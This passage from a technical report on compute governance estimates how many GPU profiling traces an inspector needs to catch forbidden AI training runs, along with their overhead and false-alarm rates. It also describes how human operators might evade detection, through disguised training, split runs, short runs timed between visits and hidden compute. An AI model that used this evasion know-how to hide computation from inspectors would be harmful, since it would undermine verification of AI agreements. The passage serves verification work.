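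Very small delays add up in the same way. *SysOM-AI* gives the example of a 1,000-GPU job with 100-millisecond steps, in which one GPU is 0.3 milliseconds late at every step. The job loses 0.3% of its speed, or about 70 GPU-hours a day, although the other 999 GPUs are working perfectly. A continuous profiler that delayed a single GPU by this much would slow the job as much as one that delayed them all.

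The multiplication gives an upper limit, because a short delay might not slow training if the recorded GPU had less work than the others and would have been waiting anyway. The video model on 3,400 GPUs had this kind of slack. Its inputs varied in length, and the busiest GPU spent 46% more time computing than the least busy one.

The inspector can therefore record more GPUs in the same job with almost no extra delay, as long as all the recordings happen together. Eight 30-second pauses delay the job by 30 seconds if they are simultaneous, but by four minutes if they happen one after another. The shorter delay is a second reason, besides comparing their exchanges, to trace all the suspected members of a hidden run at the same moment.

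In most inference, by contrast, each copy of a model runs on its own small group of GPUs, often eight or fewer, and does not wait for other copies. Pausing an eight-GPU copy for 30 seconds would waste four GPU-minutes, but it would also leave some users waiting.

### What one trace costs

To find the worst case, suppose that a trace stops a training job completely for 30 seconds. This is close to the most expensive of Alibaba's seven small tests, in which the pause lasted 28 seconds and slower steps during the recording cost about two more. Suppose also that the trace lands on a job with 20,000 GPUs. The cost is:

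30 seconds × 20,000 GPUs = 600,000 GPU-seconds, or about 167 GPU-hours.

A fleet of 100,000 GPUs provides 2.4 million GPU-hours a day, so this one trace would use about 0.007% of the day's GPU time. That is very little, though nearly as much as the 0.01% that Google's engineers reported for profiling their entire fleet.

A random trace would usually lose less GPU time, because it might land on a smaller job. A job with n of the fleet's N GPUs is drawn with probability n / N, and each draw stops n GPUs. The average GPU time lost is the length of the pause multiplied by the sum of n² over all jobs, divided by N. Suppose the fleet has one job with 20,000 GPUs, ten with 2,000 each and 60,000 GPUs running inference in groups of eight. A 30-second pause would then lose 37 GPU-hours on average, or 0.0015% of a day's work. More than 90% of that loss comes from the largest job.

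The operator might object more to the effect on the 20,000-GPU job than to the average effect. If the inspector took 50 random traces a day, about ten would be of that job. At 30 seconds each, they would delay it by five minutes a day, or 0.35%. For comparison, Tencent's engineers found that unexplained slow steps in a 4,096-GPU job had wasted about 23,800 GPU-hours, or 7% of the job's computing time. A 30-second pause of a job that size wastes 34 GPU-hours, so the slow steps wasted as much computing time as about 700 pauses.

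Continuous tracing at 2% overhead would use 48,000 GPU-hours a day on the 100,000-GPU fleet. The same GPU-hours would cover 288 worst-case traces or about 1,300 average ones. Below those numbers, occasional traces use less compute, so continuous tracing becomes attractive only if the inspector needs thousands of traces a day or cannot risk missing something between visits.

A better profiler could greatly reduce the GPU time each trace takes. Meta's system writes the file in the background, so its main overhead is the warm-up. If the warm-up stopped a 20,000-GPU job for five seconds, the trace would take 28 GPU-hours instead of 167.

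These figures leave out the risk that profiling breaks the job, as Nsight Systems did in Tencent's test. After a crash, a training job restarts from its last saved copy of the weights and repeats the lost work. If each crash lost 30 minutes of work and one trace in 1,000 caused a crash, crashes would add an average of 1.8 seconds per trace. At one in 100, they would add 18 seconds, more than half the length of the pause. The published tests are too small to tell these two rates apart. An agreement would need a long trial on real jobs before operators could be expected to accept traces of their largest runs.

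## Calculating how many traces catch a training run

The number of traces an inspector needs depends mostly on what share of the fleet's time the forbidden run takes up. A first estimate assumes that every request for a trace succeeds and that every trace landing on the run reveals it. Neither assumption is quite true, but the inspector can correct for most failures by multiplying the estimated number of traces.

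### From chip-time share to detection probability

If a run takes a share q of the fleet's chip-time, one random trace misses it with probability 1 − q. If the inspector draws each chip and moment independently, n traces all miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. The detection probability is therefore:

1 − (1 − q)^n

The hidden run in the first section took 5% of the fleet's time. Twenty traces would hit it once on average, but the chance of at least one hit is only 64%. That chance rises to 90% with 45 traces and 99% with 90 traces.

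To find n for a required detection probability p, the inspector rearranges the formula to n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q). When q is small, ln(1 − q) is almost exactly −q, so:

n ≈ ln(1/(1 − p)) / q

The top of this fraction is 0.22 for a detection probability of 20%, 0.69 for 50%, 2.3 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. Going from 90% to 99% only doubles the number of traces. The IAEA's old "low" probability of 20% would take about a tenth as many traces as its "high" probability of 90%. But catching a run a tenth of the size takes ten times as many traces, so the size target affects the inspector's workload more than the probability does.

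### A daily rate for a given size of run

The agreement would set the forbidden size in FLOP, so a formula in FLOP is more useful than one in shares. Suppose the run needs *H* FLOP and each chip does *a* FLOP per day. If the operator uses *c* chips for *T* days, the run takes *c* × *T* = *H* / *a* chip-days. The inspector takes an average of *r* traces per day, at random moments, from a fleet of *C* chips.

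1. While the run lasts, the inspector takes r × T traces on average.
2. Each of them lands on the run with probability c / C.
3. The average number of hits is r × T × c / C, which equals r × H / (a × C). The length of the run has dropped out.
4. If the moments are completely random, the chance of no hit at all is e^(−r × H / (a × C)).

Setting that chance equal to 1 − p and solving for r gives:

r = ln(1/(1 − p)) × C × a / H

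The whole fleet can compute C × a in a day. To have a 90% chance of detecting the run, the inspector therefore needs an average of 2.3 traces in the time the whole fleet would take to finish the run at full speed.

A fleet of 100,000 chips that each do 10^15 FLOP per second can do 8.64 × 10^24 FLOP a day. The table shows what the inspector would need for this fleet.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Time the whole fleet would need | Traces a day for 90% detection | Traces a year |
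|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 11.6 days | 0.2 | 73 |
| 10^25 | 1.2 days | 2 | 726 |
| 10^24 | 2.8 hours | 20 | 7,260 |

These numbers are small by industrial standards. Alibaba's inference profiler collected about 93 traces a day. At that rate, an inspector of this fleet would catch nine in ten runs of about 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

The table assumes that chips train at full speed. At 30% of peak, a run takes more than three times as many chip-days, and the inspector needs only 0.06, 0.6 or 6 traces a day. Planning for full speed would still be safer, since only the operator knows how efficient its training is.

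### Fleets in 2026

According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data center in September 2024 was xAI's Colossus 1, with a capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, and the record has doubled about every seven months since. The largest site now is Colossus 2, with the computing power of 1.475 million H100s. Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia is closer to the example, at about 81,000 H100s according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

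AI developers often spread their work over many sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates OpenAI's total at 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at that time. The table gives the number of traces a day needed for 90% detection.

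| Fleet | H100-equivalents | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 16 |
| Colossus 2 | 1.475 million | 2.9 | 29 | 293 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 3.5 | 35 | 347 |
| World, end of 2025 | 16 million | 32 | 318 | 3,180 |

Every number in the table is below the tens of thousands of GPU traces that Meta alone was collecting each day in 2023. But the numbers will grow with the fleets. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. After that much growth, an inspector would need 2.6 times as many traces to catch a run of the same size.

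The number of traces needed depends heavily on the size of the run an inspector wants to catch. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26. To catch a run of that size in a fleet like OpenAI's, an inspector would need 31 traces a day at the low end of the range and 3.5 at the high end.

The formula assumes that all chips are equally fast. In a mixed fleet, an operator would hide a run on the fastest chips, where it would take the fewest chip-days. The inspector can remove this advantage by making each chip's chance of selection proportional to its speed. The number of hits then depends only on how many FLOP the run uses, and C becomes the fleet's size in H100-equivalents.

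The number of traces needed also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an H100-equivalent measures peak speed with 8-bit numbers, which major laboratories now widely use for training. The figure of 10^15 is the H100's 16-bit speed, and chips can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. If an agreement counts both kinds of operation equally, an operator training with 8-bit numbers could finish a run in half the chip-days, and the inspector would need twice as many traces.

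### The total overhead

In the previous section's example, a trace that paused a job for 30 seconds lost an average of 37 GPU-hours on a fleet of 100,000 GPUs. Taking 20 traces a day, enough to catch runs of 10^24 FLOP, would lose 740 GPU-hours a day, or 0.03% of the fleet's time. Taking two a day would lose 0.003%. Even if all 20 traces landed on the fleet's largest job, which has 20,000 GPUs, they would use only 0.14% of the fleet's time.

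A larger fleet needs more traces, and each one may interrupt a larger job. If a fleet the size of OpenAI's had the same mix of jobs, scaled up, its largest job would use a fifth of the GPUs. Catching runs of 10^25 FLOP would take about 0.05% of the fleet's time and pause the largest job seven times a day, for three and a half minutes in total. Catching runs of 10^24 FLOP would take about 0.5% of the fleet's time and pause the largest job 69 times a day, for 2.4% of its time. That 2.4% is more than the slowdown Tencent measured for continuous kernel tracing, so the job's operator might prefer the inspector to trace it continuously.

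### Shavit's formula for inspecting chips

Shavit (2023) calculated similar numbers for a different kind of inspection in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model.) In Shavit's proposal, software built into each chip briefly freezes it at random moments and saves a copy of the part of the model's weights that the chip holds. The operator keeps the copy, and the chip stores only a hash of it, a short digital fingerprint that would not match any other data.

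Each month, inspectors examine a random sample of chips, either on site or at a neutral location. They check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering. The operator has to produce training records that account for each hash. Physical inspection is necessary because an operator with unlimited access to a chip could defeat its security features, and most ways of doing so leave visible damage.

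Suppose the inspectors examine s chips in every period of T_m days. To catch a run that lasts T days with probability p, they need:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m)))] × T_m / T

The run uses a share H / (a × T × C) of the operator's chips. A chip saves an average of f snapshots per day, so 1 − e^(−f × T_m) is the chance that it saved at least one snapshot during the period. The factor T_m / T divides the inspections among the periods.

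One of Shavit's examples is a scaled-up Chinchilla that takes 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, on an operator with 100,000 H100s. Each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, and the inspectors want a 90% chance of catching the run. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The run takes 9.9 × 10^24 / (8.64 × 10^19), or about 114,600 chip-days. Spread over 365 days, that is 314 chips, or 0.314% of the total.
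2. The chance that a chip saves at least one snapshot in 30 days is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. A random chip therefore belongs to the run and has evidence of it with probability 0.298%.
3. ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.00298) is 771 inspections over the year, or about 63 in each 30-day period.

Shavit's table also gives 771. Its caption calls the 30-day period T, but the formula calls it T_m. Treating 30 days as T, the length of the run, gives 758 instead.

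The appendix that derives the formula has several slips, which could confuse anyone checking it:

- It gives the chance of catching the run at least once as (1 − p_n)^⌈T/T_m⌉, where p_n is the chance of missing it in one period. That is the chance of catching it in every period. The right expression is 1 − p_n^⌈T/T_m⌉, and the appendix returns to it a line later.
- It uses T instead of T_m in the chance that a chip has a snapshot. With T, the example would come to 732 inspections instead of 771.
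- It ends with "≤" and tells inspectors to sample "no more than" s chips. They need at least s.
- A later proof shows that an operator cannot escape by spreading a run over more chips for less time. The proof starts from f(0) where it needs f(1), and its derivative lacks a factor of ln b. With the correction, the derivative is 1 − x + x ln x, where x is a number between 0 and 1. This is still positive, so the conclusion holds.

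None of these slips affects the main formula or the table.

Shavit also checked whether an operator could avoid detection by using fewer chips for longer. With a fixed number of inspections per period, this lowers the detection probability by less than 5%. For example, if a run uses a fifth of the operator's chips and inspectors have a 90% chance of catching it, stretching it out indefinitely lowers the chance to about 87%.

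The guarantee covers only runs that go well past the threshold. If an agreement allows runs of up to H FLOP, a snapshot from the first H FLOP doesn't prove a violation, because the operator might have stopped there. Shavit therefore promises to catch only runs of at least 2H FLOP, in which snapshots from the second H can prove the violation. The same limit applies to live traces under a threshold rule. If the agreement forbids all training, or all undeclared training, a snapshot or trace from any point in a forbidden run is evidence of a violation.

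### The estimate of 232 inspectors

Shavit used the formula to estimate how many people a worldwide inspection system would need. He assumed that there were 10 million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and that inspectors were looking for runs of about 10^25 FLOP. They would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

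That fleet, equivalent to 30 million H100s, was Shavit's guess at the world's supply after several more years of production. With the 16 million that were running at the end of 2025, the same method gives about 124 inspectors. If the supply grows 2.6-fold a year, it will reach about 42 million by the end of 2026, and the method will give about 320 inspectors. At that supply, 32 inspectors would be enough for runs of 10^26 FLOP, but the 10^24 ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require about 3,200.

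With live traces, nobody on the staff would have to handle the chips. For the fleet of 42 million and runs of 10^25 FLOP, the inspector would need about 830 traces a day. Software could sort them, and analysts would look at the unusual ones. Some people would still have to visit data centers to check that the chips on the list exist and that nobody has tampered with the profiler.

Inspecting all the world's chips also makes it harder for operators to escape detection by splitting a forbidden run. Suppose ten companies each do a tenth of a 10^25 run, and the inspector watches each fleet closely enough to catch a complete 10^25 run 90% of the time. Each company's part has only a 21% chance of producing a hit, but the average numbers of hits add up across the companies, so the chance of at least one hit is still 90%. Splitting the run helps the operators only if the inspector skips some of them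 or, under a threshold rule, fails to connect their parts.

### Stored logs and live traces

Catching the scaled-up Chinchilla would take about 733 live traces a year, close to Shavit's 771. Shavit's figure is slightly higher because 5% of chips would have saved no snapshot in a given month. A log covering a whole month has no advantage here over a trace lasting a few seconds, because the run keeps the same 314 chips busy for a year. Every snapshot on one of those chips leads to the same discovery, and the inspector has to find one of them with either method.

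Logs work better than live traces for catching short runs. If the operator finishes the same run in three days on 38,200 chips, 26% of those chips will have saved a snapshot. Inspecting about 22 chips at the end of the month would then give a 90% chance of catching the run, while live tracing would need 60 traces spread over the month. With one snapshot a day instead of one every ten days, about five inspections would be enough.

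A stored log can also show a training run that has already ended. If a whistleblower reports in June that a company trained a forbidden model in March, an inspector can check the chips' logs from March. Live traces taken in June show only what the chips are doing then, so they cannot find the March run if earlier traces missed it.

Logging, however, requires trusted software on every chip. Shavit wrote in 2023 that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Snapshots also interrupt training much more often than traces do. At one snapshot per chip every ten days, a job on 20,000 chips would stop 2,000 times a day. If each stop lasted one second and the other chips had to wait, the job would lose 2.3% of its time. By comparison, two random traces a day on a fleet of 100,000 chips would hit that job about twice every five days.

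### Traces that land on the run but do not reveal it

If an analyst recognizes only a fraction d of the traces that land on a forbidden run, the inspector needs 1/d times as many traces. At 80% recognition that is a quarter more, and at 50% it is twice as many.

This correction works only if each trace has its own chance of being recognized. If an operator disguises the run so well that every trace from it looks like permitted work, d is zero, and no number of traces will catch the run. A similar problem arises if the operator can make trace requests fail (see "Handing the profiler to an outside inspector").

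### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is harder to recognize as training, even if the operator disguises nothing, because it consists largely of inference. The model writes many answers to each question, software scores them, and then a backward pass and an optimizer update adjust the weights.

Measurements of the share of training time spent writing answers vary widely. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports at least half for a model with 1.5 billion weights on four GPUs. *SRT* (2026) found an average of 65% over four algorithms, also on a small model. Longer answers raise the share. *SortedRL* (2026) gives 70% as an example when answers can be up to 16,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). At the same length, *History Rhymes* (2025) measured 84% for a model trained on programming and 91% for one trained on mathematics. With a limit of 32,000 tokens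 or more, the share was over 95%.

*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes training two sizes of model to reason in Cantonese, in two stages. In the first stage, generation took 37% of a typical step for the smaller model and 23% for the larger, and for the larger model the training itself took longer than generation. In the second stage, generation took 81% and 87% respectively. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the share depends on the model, the task and the design of the system, so no single figure will suit every run.

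If the analyst can recognize only the part of the run that is not generation, the inspector needs the following multiples of the basic number of traces.

| Share of chip-time spent generating text | Traces needed, compared with a run that always looks like training |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 65% | 2.9 times |
| 81% | 5.3 times |
| 91% | 11 times |
| 95% | 20 times |

The published shares are shares of elapsed time, which equal shares of chip-time when every GPU alternates between generating and training. Some systems give the two jobs to separate groups of GPUs, and shares of chip-time then also depend on the size of each group.

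Longer recordings would help a little. A typical step for the smaller Cantonese model took 462 seconds, of which 373 were generation and 89 were everything else. A recording of one instant would land in those 89 seconds 19% of the time. A 60-second recording would overlap with them 32% of the time, although a slight overlap might not show enough to recognize.

The low speed of reinforcement learning offsets much of this increase. At 10% of peak, within Epoch AI's range for this kind of training, a run takes ten times as many chip-days as the basic formula assumes, so it yields ten times as many traces. If 90% of those traces show only generation, the two effects cancel, and the inspector again gets about two traces a day for a 10^25 run on the 100,000-chip fleet. But an inspector should not count on this, because *SRT* and *SortedRL* both present ways to speed up generation. As such methods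 improve, a run of a given size will take fewer chip-days and so yield fewer traces.

### Catching a run before it finishes

The formulas so far give the chance of a hit before the run ends. A hit in the last hour would count as a success, though it would come too late to stop the run. If the inspector's rate gives a 90% chance of a hit over the whole run, the chance of a hit within the first fraction x of the run is 1 − 0.1^x, which is 44% for the first quarter and 68% for the first half.

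For a 90% chance of catching the run by its halfway point, the inspector needs twice as many traces as for catching it by the end. For the same chance in the first tenth, the inspector needs ten times as many. Shavit handles early detection the same way, by shrinking the target size to a fraction of H and inspecting continuously.

The corrections multiply together. If an analyst recognizes a fraction d of the traces that show training, and only a fraction b of the run's chip-time shows it, the rate for catching the run before a fraction x of it is complete becomes:

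r = ln(1/(1 − p)) × C × a / (H × d × b × x)

For a 10^25 run on the 100,000-chip fleet, the basic rate is two traces a day. If 80% of training traces are recognized, the run is visible as training 15% of the time, and it must be caught by its halfway point, the rate rises to about 33 a day. If the chips also reach only 10% of their peak speed, it falls to 3.3.

Analysts cannot detect a run until they have examined a trace from it, however many traces they collect. At 30% of peak, this fleet could finish a 10^25 FLOP run in about four days. If analysts take a week to examine a trace, they will find such a run only after it has finished.

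### Monthly campaigns and random times

Collecting a month's traces in one visit would be easier to organize and would yield the same number of traces, but short runs could start and finish between visits. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month, or about one every 31 hours.

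Suppose the inspector of the 100,000-chip fleet takes 60 traces a month. If the moments are random, that is enough to catch a 10^25 run 90% of the time. The table compares this with taking all 60 within one hour each month, for three ways of doing the same run at full speed.

| How the operator does the run | 60 traces at random times | All 60 in one hour, on an unannounced date | All 60 in one hour, on a known date |
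|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 chips for 2.3 days | 90% | 8% | 0% |
| 10,000 chips for 11.6 days | 90% | 39% | 0% |
| 1,000 chips for 116 days | 90% | 90% | 0%, if the operator pauses the run |

If a training run were using half the fleet during a visit, 60 traces would almost certainly find it. But a run that lasts 2.3 days has only about an 8% chance of being under way on the date of the visit, so taking more traces in the same hour would hardly improve the chance of catching it.

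Monthly visits would work better against the largest runs that companies do today, because a run of several months would overlap with several visits. Epoch AI finds that training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and argues that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile. But companies choose these durations for their own convenience, and an operator with enough chips could shorten a run to avoid the inspector.

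Taking a fixed number of traces per day also leaves gaps, even if the times are random. Suppose the inspector takes exactly two traces a day, at random hours, and the operator can tell when each one happens. After the second, the operator knows there will be no more that day. On average, that leaves eight hours a day in which a hidden run could never be caught. Completely random timing, like Google's Poisson sampling, prevents this, but the number of traces then varies from day to day and is sometimes zero.

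When the formula gives a very low rate, the inspector can take more traces than it requires. For runs of 10^26 FLOP on the 100,000-chip fleet, the formula gives one trace every five days. At that rate, a run that used the whole fleet for 11.6 days would have a 10% chance of never being traced. Averaging one trace a day would reduce that chance to about one in 100,000.

### What a clean result proves

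Suppose the inspector takes 1,000 traces over 90 days from the 100,000-chip fleet and none shows forbidden training. If forbidden training had taken a share q of the fleet's time, the chance of this result would have been (1 − q)^1,000. That chance is 5% when q is 0.3%. The inspector can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that forbidden training took less than about 0.3% of the fleet's chip-time. The fleet had 9 million chip-days in that period, so 0.3% is about 27,000 chip-days, or 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP at full speed.

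The limit applies to the total of all forbidden work, whether it was one run or fifty. It also does not grow over time, as long as the inspector keeps sampling at the same rate. After a clean year, the limit on the share falls to about 0.07%, but the year has four times as many chip-days, so the limit in FLOP is still 2.3 × 10^24 for the entire year.

On a larger fleet, the same number of clean traces leaves room for a larger forbidden training run. A thousand clean traces from a fleet the size of OpenAI's would also limit forbidden work to 0.3% of chip-time, but that share is about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. To bring the limit back down to 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the inspector would need about 17,400 clean traces in the 90 days.

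The chance that an operator is complying after a clean inspection depends partly on how likely a violation was beforehand, so a 95% confidence level does not mean a 95% chance of compliance. Suppose the inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that the operator is hiding a 10^25 run, and the inspection would catch such a run 90% of the time. A clean result lowers the chance of a hidden run to about 1%. If the inspector had started from 50%, a clean result would lower the chance to about 9%.

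The limit also covers only forbidden work that an analyst would recognize. If the analyst recognizes only half of it, the limit doubles to 0.6% of chip-time. The limit also applies only to chips on the inspector's list. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects large clusters to be on such a list but warns that violators might keep small secret data centers. They could develop forbidden methods there and then do the large training run on monitored chips, because they would have too few secret ones. A clean result from the monitored fleet would be evidence against the large training run, but not against the secret research before it.

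## Judging what a trace proves

When a trace seems to show training, an inspector has to find out whether the GPU was really training and, if so, whether that training broke the agreement. Researchers have studied the first question mostly with power readings and counters. Nobody appears to have measured how often analysts misread kernel traces, so the evidence on traces is indirect.

### Recognizing training from cheap readings

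Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier to label 30-second windows of sensor readings and report 98.2% accuracy. Their data came from 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, six built for data centers and three for consumers. Of those runs, 867 were training, nearly half of them disguised. The rest were inference or unrelated work such as physics simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

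The classifier has to follow how the readings change over time, because a single snapshot can mislead. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 kinds of non-training work on one GPU model, and 101 of them had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range for training. They also trained the classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on a ninth, and it was more than 99% accurate whichever model they left out.

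They then spent five rounds trying to defeat it with 20 families of disguise, which included making training look less intense, mixing it with permitted work, and imitating other programs. Excluding the final round, when the classifier was trained on every family except the one under test, it recognized 95.2% of disguised training on average. The accuracy of 43% to 87% mentioned earlier comes from the final round, in which the evader could study the classifier's internal workings.

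Every disguise that spread training over several GPUs failed at least 99.6% of the time. This is encouraging, since a large run needs many GPUs, but no test used more than eight. The tests also included no disguises built from custom kernels and no inference services with many simultaneous users, which take up much of a large company's fleet.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested a verifier that used power readings from a single GPU and learned only from training runs of Llama, Meta's family of language models. The verifier placed training runs of Qwen, Alibaba's family, close to the Llama runs, and inference and the training of an image model much further away. BERT, an older kind of language model, fell near the boundary. Such a verifier can therefore generalize from one family of language models to another,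 but it might miss the training of a very different model.

Both methods rely on readings that pass through the operator's machine. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped their own current probe to the GPU's power cables and distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. The disguise that was hardest to detect hid small updates among long stretches of inference, and the classifier caught it only 48% to 88% of the time. They raised detection to at least 98% by adding a rule based on the brief dip in power during the optimizer update. On the four models for which they report the slowdown, their disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

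This supports the assumption in the first section that a trace covering a whole step normally reveals training. The optimizer update was visible even from outside the chip, and a trace would list its kernels individually. An operator could still rename those kernels or fuse them with others, and nobody seems to have tested this.

### How many alarms are false

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of windows that were not training, so 1,000 samples of honest work would give about 31 false alarms. Estimating from its overall accuracy of 98.2% would give only about 18, because the 1.8% error rate averages the false alarms with the 1.1% of training windows it missed.

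In the previous section, an inspector looking for runs of 10^24 FLOP in a fleet of 100,000 chips needed about 7,260 samples a year. With this classifier alone, an honest operator would face about 220 false alarms a year.

Watching every GPU continuously would produce many more false alarms. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson tested a monitor that raised an alarm only when three of five successive five-second windows looked wrong. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work on one GPU. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is enough for only a rough estimate of the rate, but even a rate 1,000 times lower would produce about 270 a day.

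A second reading can remove most false alarms if its errors are independent of the first reading's. The chance that both wrongly show training is then 3.06% × 3.06%, or about 0.09%, so the average number of false alarms in the 1,000 honest samples falls from 31 to 0.9.

Repeated checks often share errors, though. An inference service alternates between reading prompts and writing answers, and the reading uses the GPU's arithmetic units heavily, as training does. Kimpson tried two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. The one hardened against disguises labelled every window of honest prompt reading as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of those windows but missed the hardest hidden run completely. A second check of the same job with the hardened classifier would repeat the mistake.

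The table compares the two situations for a fleet of 100,000 chips, using two samples a day for 90 days and an assumed 10% chance that the fleet contains a hidden 10^25 run. In the last two columns, 1% of honest samples come from jobs that always look like training, and the other errors are independent.

| Readings that must all show training | False alarms per 1,000 honest samples, independent errors | Share of alarms that are real | False alarms per 1,000 honest samples, some errors shared | Share of alarms that are real |
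|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 4% | 31 | 4% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 57% | 10 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.03 | 98% | 10 | 11% |

A third power reading that shares the errors of the first two adds almost nothing, so the inspector needs a different kind of evidence. A kernel trace is a good candidate because it records which programs ran, not how much electricity they used. A trace of a model processing prompts would show forward passes without backward passes or optimizer updates. But if the same software on the operator's machine supplied both the power reading and the trace, tampering with that software could falsify both.

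Requiring two readings to agree also makes real training easier to miss. If each reading independently detects disguised training half the time, both will detect it only a quarter of the time, so the inspector will need four times as many samples as with perfect detection, rather than twice as many. The inspector can reduce this loss by making the first reading very sensitive and the second strict. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier allows this because it estimates the probability that each window shows training and lets the user set the threshold for an alarm.

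Evidence can also build up over time. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a power meter on a whole data center. With a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute window, an honest site would set off about three alarms a day. The paper also tested judging a whole day's readings together, with a 0.1% false-alarm rate for the day. The strongest disguise it found hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but the daily test still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small training experiments, the disguise also raised the computation needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%. The meter detects a regular rhythm in power use, so other work with a similar rhythm would set it off every day, however long the inspector watched.

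### If all training is forbidden

If all training is banned on certain chips, one confirmed trace from a covered chip may be enough to show a violation. The operator could still deny that it was training a model. In one of Kimpson's tests, the GPU did all the work of training but discarded every update to the weights. The monitor flagged every window, just as it did for real training. A kernel trace would show the optimizer running, but not whether the program kept the updates.

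The agreement could avoid this dispute by forbidding the computation itself, such as repeated backward passes and weight updates, regardless of what the operator does with the result. It would then need exemptions for hardware tests and for research that runs backward passes to study a finished model. These exemptions would have to be too small to fit a useful training run.

### Estimating the size of a run

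If a rule sets a threshold for the size of a run, the inspector also has to estimate that size. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe two ways to estimate the computation used in training. One counts the operations the model needs for each example and multiplies by the number of examples. The other multiplies the number of chips, their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed the chips reached.

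Outsiders usually have to guess the last of these numbers, but a trace lets the inspector measure the speed directly:

1. Add up the FLOP of the matrix multiplications in one training step. Suppose the total is 9.3 × 10^13.
2. Divide by the length of the step. If the step takes 310 milliseconds, the GPU does 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second.
3. Multiply by the number of GPUs in the run. With 10,000, the run does 3 × 10^18 FLOP per second.
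4. Multiply by the run's duration. Forty days is about 3.5 million seconds, so the total is about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP.

This run is just over a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the inspector may have trouble proving it, because one trace does not show how many other GPUs took part. Suppose the inspector traces 50 random chips of the 100,000 at the same moment, and five of them show the same kernels and exchange data at the same times. The best estimate is that the run uses a tenth of the fleet, or 10,000 GPUs, but the 95% range is about 3,300 to 21,800 GPUs, or 3.4 × 10^24 to 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Even 500 simultaneous traces with 50 matches would leave a range of 7,500 to 13,000 GPUs, which still extends both below and above the threshold.

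Measuring a run's size by random sampling would take many hits, so after the first hit the inspector should stop drawing chips at random and trace the GPUs that exchange data with the one already found. The operator's job scheduler could list those GPUs, and traces could confirm the list.

A run's duration is also hard to judge from a few samples. If two random samples fall within a run, the time between them averages only a third of the run's length. With five samples, the time between the first and last averages two-thirds. Continuous counters on those GPUs would show more precisely when the heavy work began, provided the operator could not alter them.

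Commercial records are another check. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate each customer's total FLOP from allocation logs, compare it with the bill and report it to the US government twice a year. This helps when the customer is the suspect and the cloud company is honest, but a company training on its own chips has no independent bill to compare against.

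The inspector could also estimate the computation from electricity. *flop around and find out llm training workload size* tests this on 88 kinds of small training job, run on two Nvidia V100s, an older GPU. The estimates had a median error of 10.4%. Deliberate attempts to fool the estimator raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. An error that large would make a run of 10^25 FLOP look like one of 5.9 × 10^24.

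These were all recognizable training jobs. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) covers nearly 3,000 runs on six GPU models and finds that power rises linearly with the share of peak speed that training reaches. But the line differs by GPU model, number format and batch size, so the inspector must already know a good deal about the job.

Power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much computation an operator could hide. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the energy per operation on Nvidia A100 chips and found that it ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, depending mostly on the number format. An operator could therefore declare operations that use more energy, run ones that use less, and use the difference for hidden work. In the worst case, an inspector with only power readings could not rule out hidden computation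 equal to 116% of the chip's full capacity in the declared format. If the inspector could also rerun the declared work and impose further restrictions, that limit fell to 5.9%.

### Large runs split into small jobs

An operator could stay below a threshold by training in stages or by running several parallel jobs that exchange updates. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting rules.

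Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that cloud companies could catch most of it. They make five assumptions:

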